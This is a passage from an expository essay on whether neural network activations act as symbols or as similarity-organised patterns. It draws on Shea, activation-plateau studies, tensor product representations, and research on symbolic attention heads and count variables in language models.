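Shea illustrates the idea with a network that sorts greyscale pictures of clothing. A t-SNE plot of its third hidden layer shows the activation patterns in clusters. The clusters alone don't show that regions of the space work like symbols, because later layers might use the differences within a cluster. Regions can also work like symbols without clusters. If patterns filled the space evenly and the next layer responded only to which side of a line they were on, each side would work as a symbol.

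### Clusters and polytopes as vehicles

The idea that regions carry content is older than this example. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, asked which things in a network are the vehicles, or carriers, of content, and described networks in which single hidden units represent nothing. His later paper, *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, gives the example of NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987. It learned to turn English text into phonemes, the sounds of speech. Its hidden activation space had no relevant divisions before training, but afterwards the patterns for vowels occupied one part and those for consonants another. Later processing used this distinction to produce the right phoneme. Shea concludes that the two parts represent vowels and consonants.

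These regions can carry content, but they are not symbols in the narrow sense. NETtalk has to pronounce different vowels differently, and information about a letter reaches the output through the hidden layer, so the differences between patterns within the vowel region must matter too.

Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, proposes regions with a more definite shape. These are polytopes, which have flat sides, such as a triangle on a plane. Azhar defines the content of a polytope partly by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

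ReLU networks have their own polytopes. Each unit in the next layer is on for patterns on one side of a flat boundary and off for those on the other, and together these boundaries divide the space into polytopes. Within a polytope, no unit switches on or off, so the output changes linearly with the pattern and processing is still graded. In the two-pixel network, the patterns (3, 4) and (4, 3) both turn the output unit on, but they produce 24 and 25. The unit would ignore the difference between them only if it were off for both. For example, if it also subtracted 30, its sums would be −6 and −5, and ReLU would turn both into 0.

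### Patterns that are symbolic in one respect

Shea also describes two intermediate cases. In one, clusters distinguish categories, and a pattern's position within its cluster represents the individual's size. Suppose a ferry company's network takes pictures of dogs and vans as input, and assigns each dog a kennel and each van a space on deck. Within the dog region, patterns for larger dogs lead to larger kennels. At the boundary with the van region, the output switches from kennels to deck spaces, and the right kennel for a small dog has no bearing on where a van should go. The clusters therefore work like symbols for the categories, although the patterns within each cluster are organised by size.

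In the other case, the regions lie in a meaningful order. A network that recognises faces might have a separate region for each person and arrange these regions by how dominant the person looks. If later layers relied on this order, perhaps to predict which of two people would give way, a single pattern would represent both who someone is and how dominant they are. Identity would depend only on which region the pattern fell in, and dominance on where it lay in the order.

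Llama 3.1 8B might represent the weekdays with seven symbol-like regions of activation space, arranged in a ring. Mallory argues that a single network may contain several kinds of representational vehicle and several formats.

### Steepness

Shea supposes that the results on the two sides of a boundary are discontinuous. Standard layers compute continuous functions, so a network can only approximate a jump by responding steeply near the boundary. A unit with a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, shows how gradual the change from organised patterns to symbols can be. Centred on 0.5, the function is

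output = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − 0.5))),

where *x* is the input and *k* the steepness.

| Input | Output at steepness 4 | Output at steepness 20 | Output at steepness 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.00000 |

At steepness 4, the outputs are almost the same as the inputs, and 0.6 remains about twice as far from 0.4 as from 0.7. At steepness 100, 0.6 and 0.7 produce almost the same output, and 0.4 produces a different one. There is no particular steepness at which the inputs become symbols.

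Even the steepest unit in the table leaves a difference of 0.00005 between its responses to 0.6 and 0.7. A later unit with a weight of 20,000 would stretch that difference to about 0.9, although such a large weight is unlikely in practice. The steep unit also preserves differences between inputs close to the boundary, giving 0.27 for 0.49 and 0.73 for 0.51. A steep response therefore produces symbols only if the patterns stay away from the boundary and later layers do not magnify the remaining differences.

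### Stable regions in language models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such steps by gradually turning one activation pattern into another. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". They recorded the patterns *A* and *B* at the last token after the first layer. Then they put the mixture

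*A* + *α*(*B* − *A*)

into the model for 50 values of *α* from 0 to 1, and measured how far the pattern in the last layer moved.

Janiak and colleagues gradually changed a language model's activations from one prompt's pattern to another's and measured how the output changed. For one pair of prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped around the middle, and then hardly changed again. They call the stretches with little change stable regions, and other researchers call them activation plateaus. When the two prompts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output instead changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that the patterns for "mist" and "dust" lie in the same region.

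Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the output changed almost evenly. The jumps appeared during training, became steeper as it continued, and were steeper in larger models. Models therefore learn plateaus rather than having them because of how transformers are built. Janiak and colleagues named the Gemma models as an exception, but later work has found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B as well.

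It is less clear what the regions represent. In one of the models, the pairs with the most even response always ended in the same token, and those with the steepest jumps ended in different ones. In one of the even pairs, one fragment was about someone striking up a tune and the other was about the sale of furniture, but both ended in "the". Janiak and colleagues take these results as support for a link between the regions and meaning, but after a single layer, a pattern may mainly identify the current word. No text contains a mixture of "very" and "in", so a sharp division between words is unsurprising and doesn't show that the model divides up meanings in the same way.

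The model's output also changes steadily between "mist" and "dust", which doesn't fit Shea's definition. If the model ignored differences within a region, its output would not change at all between the two words. The plots show each change as a fraction of the total for that pair, so a steady line might represent a very small change. But even a small change means that the difference has some effect.

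Janiak and colleagues also concluded that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They found that hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between the two ends of a path that seemed to cross one boundary between stable regions. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. They compared only the ends of the path, so many of the units could have switched at the boundary, in which case the parts of the path inside stable regions would cross fewer polytopes than the total suggests.

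Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) later found some support for this suspicion in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*. They counted the switches at each step of such a path in GPT-2 Large and found that the switches were denser at the boundary than elsewhere.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced where the plateaus come from. Each layer made the flat parts flatter and the jump steeper, so the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement mattered most. Besides attention, each layer has a module called an MLP, which applies weights and a non-linear function to the pattern at each position separately. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLPs' outputs fixed at their average along the path, but holding attention's outputs fixed had little effect. Some pairs of prompts showed no plateau even when nothing was held fixed.

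A chain of sigmoids shows how many moderate steps can add up to a steep one. Suppose each layer applies a sigmoid of steepness 8 to the result of the previous layer:

| Input | After one layer | After two layers | After five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The values 0.6 and 0.7 are still clearly different after one layer but almost the same after five. A pattern in an early layer can therefore work like a symbol in its effect on the network's output, while its effect on the next layer is still graded. Whether a region counts as a symbol depends on how much of the later processing one includes.

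In GPT-2 small, the plateaus are concentrated around the activation patterns that the model normally uses. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that the model tolerated larger disturbances around patterns it had produced than around random points drawn from a distribution with the same average and pattern of variation. It was also less tolerant around artificial patterns than around its own. The artificial patterns were assembled with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few directions.

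### Error correction and feature directions

The plateaus may exist because they correct errors. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input that has its own direction in activation space. These directions have to overlap, so active features interfere with one another, as the words did in Prieto and colleagues' network. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network could compute with such features. In one task, a single layer receives many on/off features and has to work out, for every pair, whether both are on. To compute reliably, a network has to suppress the interference while preserving the features that are actually on.

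Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They expected a model to be more sensitive to a change in the direction of one feature than to a change in a mixture of two. They turned the residual-stream pattern *a* at the last token in layer 2 through an angle *α*:

new pattern = cos *α* × *a* + sin *α* × (length of *a*) × *u*,

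where *u* is a direction of length 1 at right angles to *a*. For example, turning (5, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (4.33, 2.5), which still has length 5. Any effect therefore comes from the change of direction, not from a longer or shorter pattern.

They then measured how far the pattern in the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement each direction could cause alone and set the threshold at half the smaller one.

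To estimate the feature direction for gender, they subtracted the average pattern for sentences such as "She ran home" from the average for matching sentences such as "He ran home". They did the same for 13 other contrasts, including wealth and verb tense, and for ten natural languages and nine programming languages.

A single exponent, *p*, summarises how a pair of directions compares with its mixtures. Let *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> be the angles at which the two directions break the plateau alone, and *α* the angle for a mixture. The angle *φ* sets the proportions of the mixture, with 45° for equal parts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the *p* that best fitted

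(sin *α* cos *φ* / sin *α*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> + (sin *α* sin *φ* / sin *α*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*p*</sup> = 1.

Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°. The exponent then determines the angle for an equal mixture:

| Exponent | Plateau-breaking angle for an equal mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| Unlimited | 45° |

With an exponent of 2, the model treats the two directions the same as their mixtures. If the exponent is infinite, the plateau ends only when one of the features reaches its own threshold.

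An exponent of 2 would also leave too few special directions for superposition, which represents more features than the space has dimensions. On a plane, the breaking points would form an ellipse, which is narrowest along only one line, so three directions could not all be more sensitive than the mixtures between them.

The researchers measured these exponents in Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean exponent | Median exponent |
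|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched sentences | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Average differences between randomly paired patterns | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components, along which the patterns vary most | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.02 |

Differences between randomly paired patterns are the strictest control because they come from real patterns and lack only a shared concept. When the researchers gradually turned the contrast directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The contrast directions also had exponents above 2 in five other language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

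The effect is consistent but small, since an exponent of 2.3 delays the break by only 1.5° in the example. The true effect may be larger if the directions used were imprecise. In a small artificial network with known feature directions, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for those directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report from preliminary work that some directions with high exponents do not otherwise behave like features.

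### Rounding and noise removal

The plateaus could mean that the model treats its patterns as symbols, or that it removes noise from values that remain graded. Suppose one unit carries an animal's size on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second unit, which should be at 0, carries only interference. A layer that rounds would turn the pattern (0.6, 0.05) into (1, 0), while a layer that removes noise would turn it into (0.6, 0). Both layers would give the same output as before if the second value changed from 0.05 to 0.08, so both have a plateau. If the first value rose from 0.6 to 0.7, only the output of the layer that removes noise would change.

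Random disturbances cannot distinguish these possibilities. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given direction, so almost all of a random disturbance would count as noise and both layers would suppress it. The theory of error correction does not distinguish them either if its features are on or off, because rounding and removing noise are the same operation when the only correct values are 0 and 1.

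An exponent of 2.3 doesn't measure how symbol-like a model's features are. The exponent describes the angle at which different mixtures break the plateau, not how flat the plateau is. In the artificial network, it was only a little above 3 even though the features were on or off by design.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that the model does not treat a whole pattern as one symbol. Turning a pattern towards poverty made Gemma-2-9B write about poor people, turning it towards the feminine end of gender made it write about women, and mixing the two directions made it write about a homeless woman. Wealth and gender can evidently vary separately within a pattern. At every angle, turning a pattern towards wealth or gender also usually moved the later pattern further than turning it in a random direction, so the plateau is not equally flat in all directions.

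For quantities, the evidence favours noise removal. A model that counts characters has to distinguish 42 from 43. In Llama 3.2, moving along the curve for the mean of a list of numbers shifted the predicted mean. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that natural patterns may lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and that the model may return slightly disturbed patterns to it. Movement along the surface could then still have graded effects. Some doubt remains because counts and words come in separate steps. A row of small plateaus, one for each count, would also distinguish 42 from 43, and would be an example of Shea's ordered regions.

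A decisive experiment needs a quantity that can take any value, such as the mean of a list of numbers, which can be 450 or 450.5. A researcher could record a model's natural activation patterns for many closely spaced means, fit a curve to some of them, and use the rest to check that the curve passes through patterns the model really produces. She could then start from the pattern for 450, move the same distance either along the curve or at right angles to it, and record the mean the model predicts in each case.

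| Change to the pattern for a mean of 450 | Prediction if the region is a symbol | Prediction if the model removes noise |
|---|---|---|
| Short move away from the curve | About 450 | About 450 |
| Equally short move along the curve, to the pattern for 455 | About 450 | About 455 |
| Longer moves along the curve | No change, then a jump | A steady rise |

She would have to repeat the test at several layers, because a chain of layers can turn a graded value into a step. She would also have to check outputs other than the mean, since the model might use a difference that does not affect its prediction of the mean, such as a difference in spread.

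The same test would work on an image classifier, where symbols seem more likely. Guest and Love had already called the patterns in one classifier's late layers symbol-like. If that classifier's patterns for small and large dogs differ, the researcher could move from one to the other through patterns for medium-sized dogs. If none of the output probabilities changed along the way, the region for dogs would be a symbol with respect to size. If the probability of "wolf" rose with the size of the dog, the network would still be using differences within the region.

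## Symbol structures built from activation vectors

A region of activation space that works like a symbol stands for a single thing, such as a dog. The symbols of language and logic also combine. In "dogs chase cats", the positions of "dogs" and "cats" determine who chases whom. According to the strongest rival to Shea's description, networks succeed at language, logic and arithmetic because their vectors, despite appearances, form structures of this kind. The two views may not conflict, since Shea's claim is about whether degrees of similarity matter and the rival claim is about whether representations have parts that combine.

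### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbol system explains this easily, because the two sentences have the same parts in different positions and the same rules apply to both. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this left connectionists with a dilemma: either a network's patterns have no such parts and its systematic behaviour is unexplained, or they do and the network is just one way of building a symbol system.

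Adding up the vectors for the words in a sentence loses track of who does what to whom. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0.8, 0.6). The two nouns sum to (1.8, 0.6) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and the verb adds the same vector to each, so the total doesn't show who is chasing. Cognitive scientists call the problem of representing which noun has which role the binding problem.

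The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product representation, which he set out at length in 1990. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each with a role, such as subject or object. Every filler *f* and every role *r* has its own vector. Binding multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role, which gives a table, *f* ⊗ *r*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is

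*f*<sub>*i*</sub> × *r*<sub>*j*</sub>.

The representation of the whole sentence is the sum of these tables. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1):

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "Cats" as subject | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "Dogs" as object | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0.6 |
| "Cats chase dogs" (the sum of the two) | 1, 0.8 | 0, 0.6 |
| "Dogs chase cats" | 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0 |

The two sentences now have different representations. To find which word has a role, one takes the dot product of each row with the role vector, a step called unbinding. For the subject of "cats chase dogs", the dot products are 1 and 0, the vector for "cats". For the object, they are 0.8 and 0.6, the vector for "dogs". Unbinding uses only weighted sums, so a single network layer can do it.

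Roles need not be at right angles. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8), the rows for "cats chase dogs" would be (1.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 0.48). Unbinding with the subject role would give (1.48, 0.36), which is "cats" plus 0.6 times "dogs". Unbinding with (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), the vector for "cats", because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions can therefore hold two roles, and including the verb would require a third dimension.

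### Replacing a network's patterns with a formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, ask whether ordinary networks learn tensor products without being designed to use them.

Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess about which fillers and roles each input contains. A second model then learns a vector for every filler and every role, along with weights *W* and constants *b*, so that

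*W*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *b*

comes as close as possible to the network's own pattern for that input. The weights *W* allow for patterns that are stretched or rotated versions of a tensor product. The researchers then put the calculated pattern into the network in place of the real one, let the run finish, and count how often the whole output is correct.

The first tests used small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, average accuracy was at least 97.3% for every design and task. Accuracy was lower when the role was the pair of letters on either side, even though there are 729 such roles and only 21 positions. Having more adjustable values is therefore not enough for success. The formula is also restrictive. For example, if roles are positions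 from the left, the pattern for Q M Z minus the pattern for Q S plus the pattern for V S has to equal the pattern for V M Z. Most functions that a network could compute would break this rule.

McCoy and colleagues then examined seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They guessed that a model's activation pattern at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that pattern alone. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders made no errors, whether they received the real patterns or patterns calculated from three roles (subject, verb and object). For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on syntax, so the pattern at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order.

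This experiment does not show whether the language models use the structure, because the researchers trained the decoders themselves. A more demanding test used GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with published weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, including turning sentences into the passive and predicting the output of a short program. The researchers left the instructions unchanged but replaced the patterns for the variable part of the input, at every token and in every layer. With roles designed for each task, the average accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

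Those roles were elaborate. In "The spy helped the poet", the formula treated the pattern at "poet" as containing all five words, each with a role combining its own position with that of "poet". The researchers assigned the roles using a program that parsed every input, so the result is good evidence about the form of the patterns, but not about how GPT-OSS works out which word is the subject. McCoy and colleagues leave that question to later work.

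### Moving a word from one role to another

A critic in the spirit of Fodor and Pylyshyn could object that a sum of tables has no real parts. In the earlier example, the number 1.48 comes partly from "cats" and partly from "dogs", and neither word exists separately in the network. The best way to answer this objection is to change one supposed part and test whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

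Since the formula is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one filler-role pair from a pattern and add another. In the paper's opening example, the input is "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The experimenter subtracts the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and adds the one for "clever" as an adjective of the object. The network's output then fits the sentence "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

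Across 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3%. Some edits replaced a filler, for example turning −2 + 3 × −4 into −2 + 8 × −4, which changed the answer from −14 to −34. Others moved a filler to a new role. On the task of putting a sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89.2% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the edits at the affected word alone, leaving the patterns at later words unchanged. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but moving one worked much less well. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about the word's position across later words.

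These edits would also work if the network had an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for "scientist as subject" and another for "scientist as object", because DISCOVER could have memorised them. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it to sentences with "scientist" in other roles but never as the subject, then use it to calculate the pattern for a sentence with a scientist as its subject. If the network's patterns for the combinations were unrelated, the formula could do no better than assign the leftover words to the leftover roles at random. With *n* new combinations, the chance of a correct assignment is 1/*n*!, or one in six for three. Accuracy was far above this in nearly every case, except for GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one of the small transformers.

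### Approximate symbol systems

McCoy and colleagues favour a position Smolensky calls limitivism, on which networks come close to symbol systems without ever quite implementing them, rather than concluding that Fodor and Pylyshyn were right. One of their reasons is that about a tenth of the edits failed. But a slightly inaccurate formula or a poor choice of roles would make some edits fail even in a network that perfectly implemented a symbol system.

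Their other reason comes from the full stops, where the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of the more varied sentences correctly from the real patterns and 96% from the calculated ones, although it was trained only on real ones. The formula apparently isolates a structure that the real patterns contain in a noisy form. However, what is noise for the decoder may still be useful to the language model. Repeating a sentence doesn't require information about shades of meaning or predictions of what comes next.

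### Attention heads that track variables

A tensor product describes how a network could store a structure. Other research concerns whether networks reason with variables, as a logician does with *x* and *y*. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B short puzzles made of random words. In one kind, each example follows the pattern ABA:

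cup, river, cup
lamp, fox, lamp
moon, nail, …

The answer is "moon". In the other kind, the examples follow the pattern ABB, so the answer would be "nail". The words themselves don't help, because the pattern depends only on which of them are the same. The model answered 95% correctly.

According to Yang and colleagues, three kinds of attention head work in sequence to solve the puzzle. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the third word of each example with the first two and pass on the position of the match, in effect labelling the word A or B. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these labels to predict the next label. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word with that label in the unfinished line and copy it.

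The researchers used pairs of prompts such as "lamp, fox, lamp" and "fox, lamp, lamp" to separate a head's information about the letter from its information about the word. Both prompts end in "lamp", but it is A in the first and B in the second. If a head passed on only the word, copying its output from one prompt to the other would make no difference. For a small number of heads, copying the output moved the model's answer towards the other rule's answer. Switching off the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while switching off almost all the less important heads in the same layers had little effect.

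The labels are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the letter was the same, but were also somewhat more similar when the word was the same. Yang and colleagues suggest that such traces of the words might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is identical.

### What makes networks develop variables

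In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on similar puzzles to find out when the labels appear. They subtracted the average activation pattern for a third word that is A and added the average for one that is B, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of puzzles in which the network then gives the answer required by the other rule. A high flip rate means the same change works whatever the words are.

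| Training data | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same letter | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

The result for 200 examples means little, because those networks never learned to solve new puzzles. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 did, but their flip rate was only 5% when they first became accurate. A network can therefore generalise to new puzzles of the same kind without abstract labels, although the flip rate rose sharply even in these networks with much longer training. The labels help when the data change. When each word was tied to one letter during training and the researchers then reversed the assignments, networks with a small vocabulary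 failed and those with a large vocabulary succeeded.

The network's design mattered much less. Plain layered networks without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Diverse data also produced abstract labels in a second task, where a network had to read "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and answer "tall".

The small transformers reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. Instead, they rotated the activation pattern at the last word by an amount that depended on the rule, which moved the right answer into the directions that determine the output. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads appear only when training includes a greater variety of rules.

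### A count with graded errors

Symbolic algorithms also have variables that hold numbers, and the question of similarity arises directly for these variables. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to take in 1 to 20 items and then, after a signal, respond the same number of times. Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they process one token at a time and carry a single hidden pattern from each token to the next.

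A program could solve this task with one variable that counts up by one for each item and down by one for each response, and another that records whether the signal has come. To look for these variables, the researchers learned a rotation of the hidden pattern to put the count into certain dimensions and everything else into others. They then copied the count dimensions from one run into another. Suppose a network has just seen its seventh item and receives the count from a run that has reached three. If the signal comes next, the network should respond three times.

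These swaps usually worked in networks that had learned the task with different tokens for items and responses. They also gave better evidence than correlations. In one network of 20 units, the activity of two units rose and fell with the count, but swapping their activity produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time. Swapping the activity along a single learned direction, which combined many units, produced it 82.6% of the time.

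The variable is symbol-like because it can change independently of the rest of the pattern, but the errors are graded. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or when the old and new counts were far apart. In a computer program, overwriting one number with another is equally reliable whatever the numbers are. Grant, Goodman and McClelland compare the graded errors with the size and distance effects in human judgements of number. The distance parallel is loose because people find it easier to compare numbers that are further apart.

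The errors with large numbers may also have a simpler cause. A network that counts to 15 passes through every smaller number on the way, so both the networks and the method for finding the count had more examples of small numbers to learn from. The activation patterns are better evidence that the count is organised. In one network, they moved along a line as items appeared and back along a parallel line as the network responded, so neighbouring counts had nearby patterns and the same step always meant one more or one less.

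Successful swaps of this kind do not always identify the algorithm a network uses. When items and responses were the same token, a rotation no longer isolated the count well. A more flexible method that could also stretch the space raised the success rate above 95%, but it did equally well for a rival program with two separate counts. Two-layer transformers kept no running count. Replacing a token's entire activation pattern after the first layer left their behaviour unchanged about 96% of the time, because they recomputed the total from all the tokens at every step.

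### Similarity between bound pairs

The count shows that a variable in an algorithm can have organised values. Tensor products allow the same for words in a sentence. The dot product of two bound pairs is the sum, over all the cells of the two tables, of *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*r*<sub>*j*</sub> × *f*′<sub>*i*</sub>*r*′<sub>*j*</sub>. This sum factorises:

(*f* ⊗ *r*) · (*f*′ ⊗ *r*′) = (*f* · *f*′) × (*r* · *r*′).

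The similarity of two filler-role pairs is the similarity of their fillers multiplied by the similarity of their roles. As an example, "cats" and "dogs" have the same vectors as earlier, "vans" is (0, −1), and the roles are (1, 0) for subject and (0.6, 0.8) for object. All these vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosines.

| Compared with "cats" as subject | Similarity of fillers | Similarity of roles | Similarity of pairs |
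|---|---|---|---|
| "Dogs" as subject | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "Cats" as object | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Dogs" as object | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| "Vans" as subject | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Binding therefore preserves the similarities between words, so later weights will process "dogs" as a subject in much the same way as "cats" as a subject.

A symbol structure can also do without such similarities. Suppose each word has its own unit, so that every two words are at right angles, and return to roles at right angles. The cosine between whole sentences then depends on which kind of filler the network uses:

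| Compared with "cats chase dogs" | Organised fillers | One unit per word |
|---|---|---|
| "Dogs chase cats" | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Vans chase dogs" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unbinding recovers every word exactly in both versions, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought applies equally to both, but only the first version has organised constituents. The first version also shows why the similarity of whole patterns can mislead. Its pattern for "dogs chase cats" is more similar to its pattern for "cats chase dogs" than the one for "vans chase dogs" is, even though the dogs and cats have swapped roles. A network that unbinds the roles won't confuse the two sentences, because it relies on the similarity of the fillers in each role rather than of the whole sentences.

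DISCOVER fits both versions because it can learn any vector for any filler. Comparing the learned vectors would not show which version a network uses, because *W* can undo any stretching of them, as the second layer did in the linear networks discussed earlier. *W* can also change the similarities between the final patterns, so the product rule holds exactly only before *W* is applied. A better test would fill one role with a mixture of two fillers, such as half "cats" and half "dogs", and record whether the network's output changes gradually with the proportions. McCoy and colleagues used only unmixed fillers, but they note that the formula allows mixtures and propose studying them.

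Networks often fail with familiar words in new positions. For example, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn suitable vectors only for the combinations it has encountered. The dot-product rule for learning may provide another reason. When an output unit learns something about hedgehogs as subjects, its score for hedgehogs as objects changes in proportion to the similarity between the role vectors. If those vectors are at right angles, which makes unbinding easiest, the score does not change at all, so the learning does not carry over to the other role.

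### Combination and indifference to similarity

The experiments with DISCOVER support the view that activation patterns have parts with contents of their own, and therefore that many of these patterns are not cases of what Shea calls mere organisation. But they do not show that processing ignores how similar the parts are. The experiments on counting suggest that similarity does matter to processing, since they revealed a variable of a symbolic algorithm whose values lie in order along a line.

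In the ABA puzzles, by contrast, the right answer depends only on which words are the same. Once a head has labelled a word A, the steps that predict the next letter should be the same for "lamp" as for "fox", and it should not matter whether "lamp" resembles "candle". Words in these puzzles come close to being symbols in the narrow sense. The high flip rates support this, since the same change to the pattern works for all words. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that processing always relies on the similarity between vehicles.

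Even so, the model has to detect which words are the same, and attention does this by comparing vectors. If the query at the third word has a dot product of 8 with the key of the matching word and 2 with the key of the other, the match gets 99.8% of the attention. If the other word were similar enough to have a dot product of 7, the match would get only 73%. Randomly chosen words are rarely that similar, so the puzzles hardly test the effect of similarity. Puzzles built from close pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch", would test whether the model treats all different words as equally different.

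The labels themselves are less informative about similarity. There are only two, as with Revere's lantern signals, so there is only one distance between them and no other to compare it with. To test whether processing uses degrees of similarity between variables, researchers would need a task with many variables, some of which call for more similar treatment than others.

Abstract labels therefore limit Shea's claim without refuting it. The same pattern can contain a label that is independent of the word and a vector for the word that retrieval heads later use, so classifying the whole pattern as symbolic or organised makes little sense. The claim that patterns are "typically" organised has to be about particular families of vehicles within a pattern, and nobody has counted those. Abstract labels may not be rare, since they appeared whenever the training data were diverse enough, and language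 models' training data are very diverse. But all the puzzles used arbitrary words, whose meanings were useless for solving them. In ordinary text, a word's meaning helps to predict what comes next, so there is much less benefit in discarding it.
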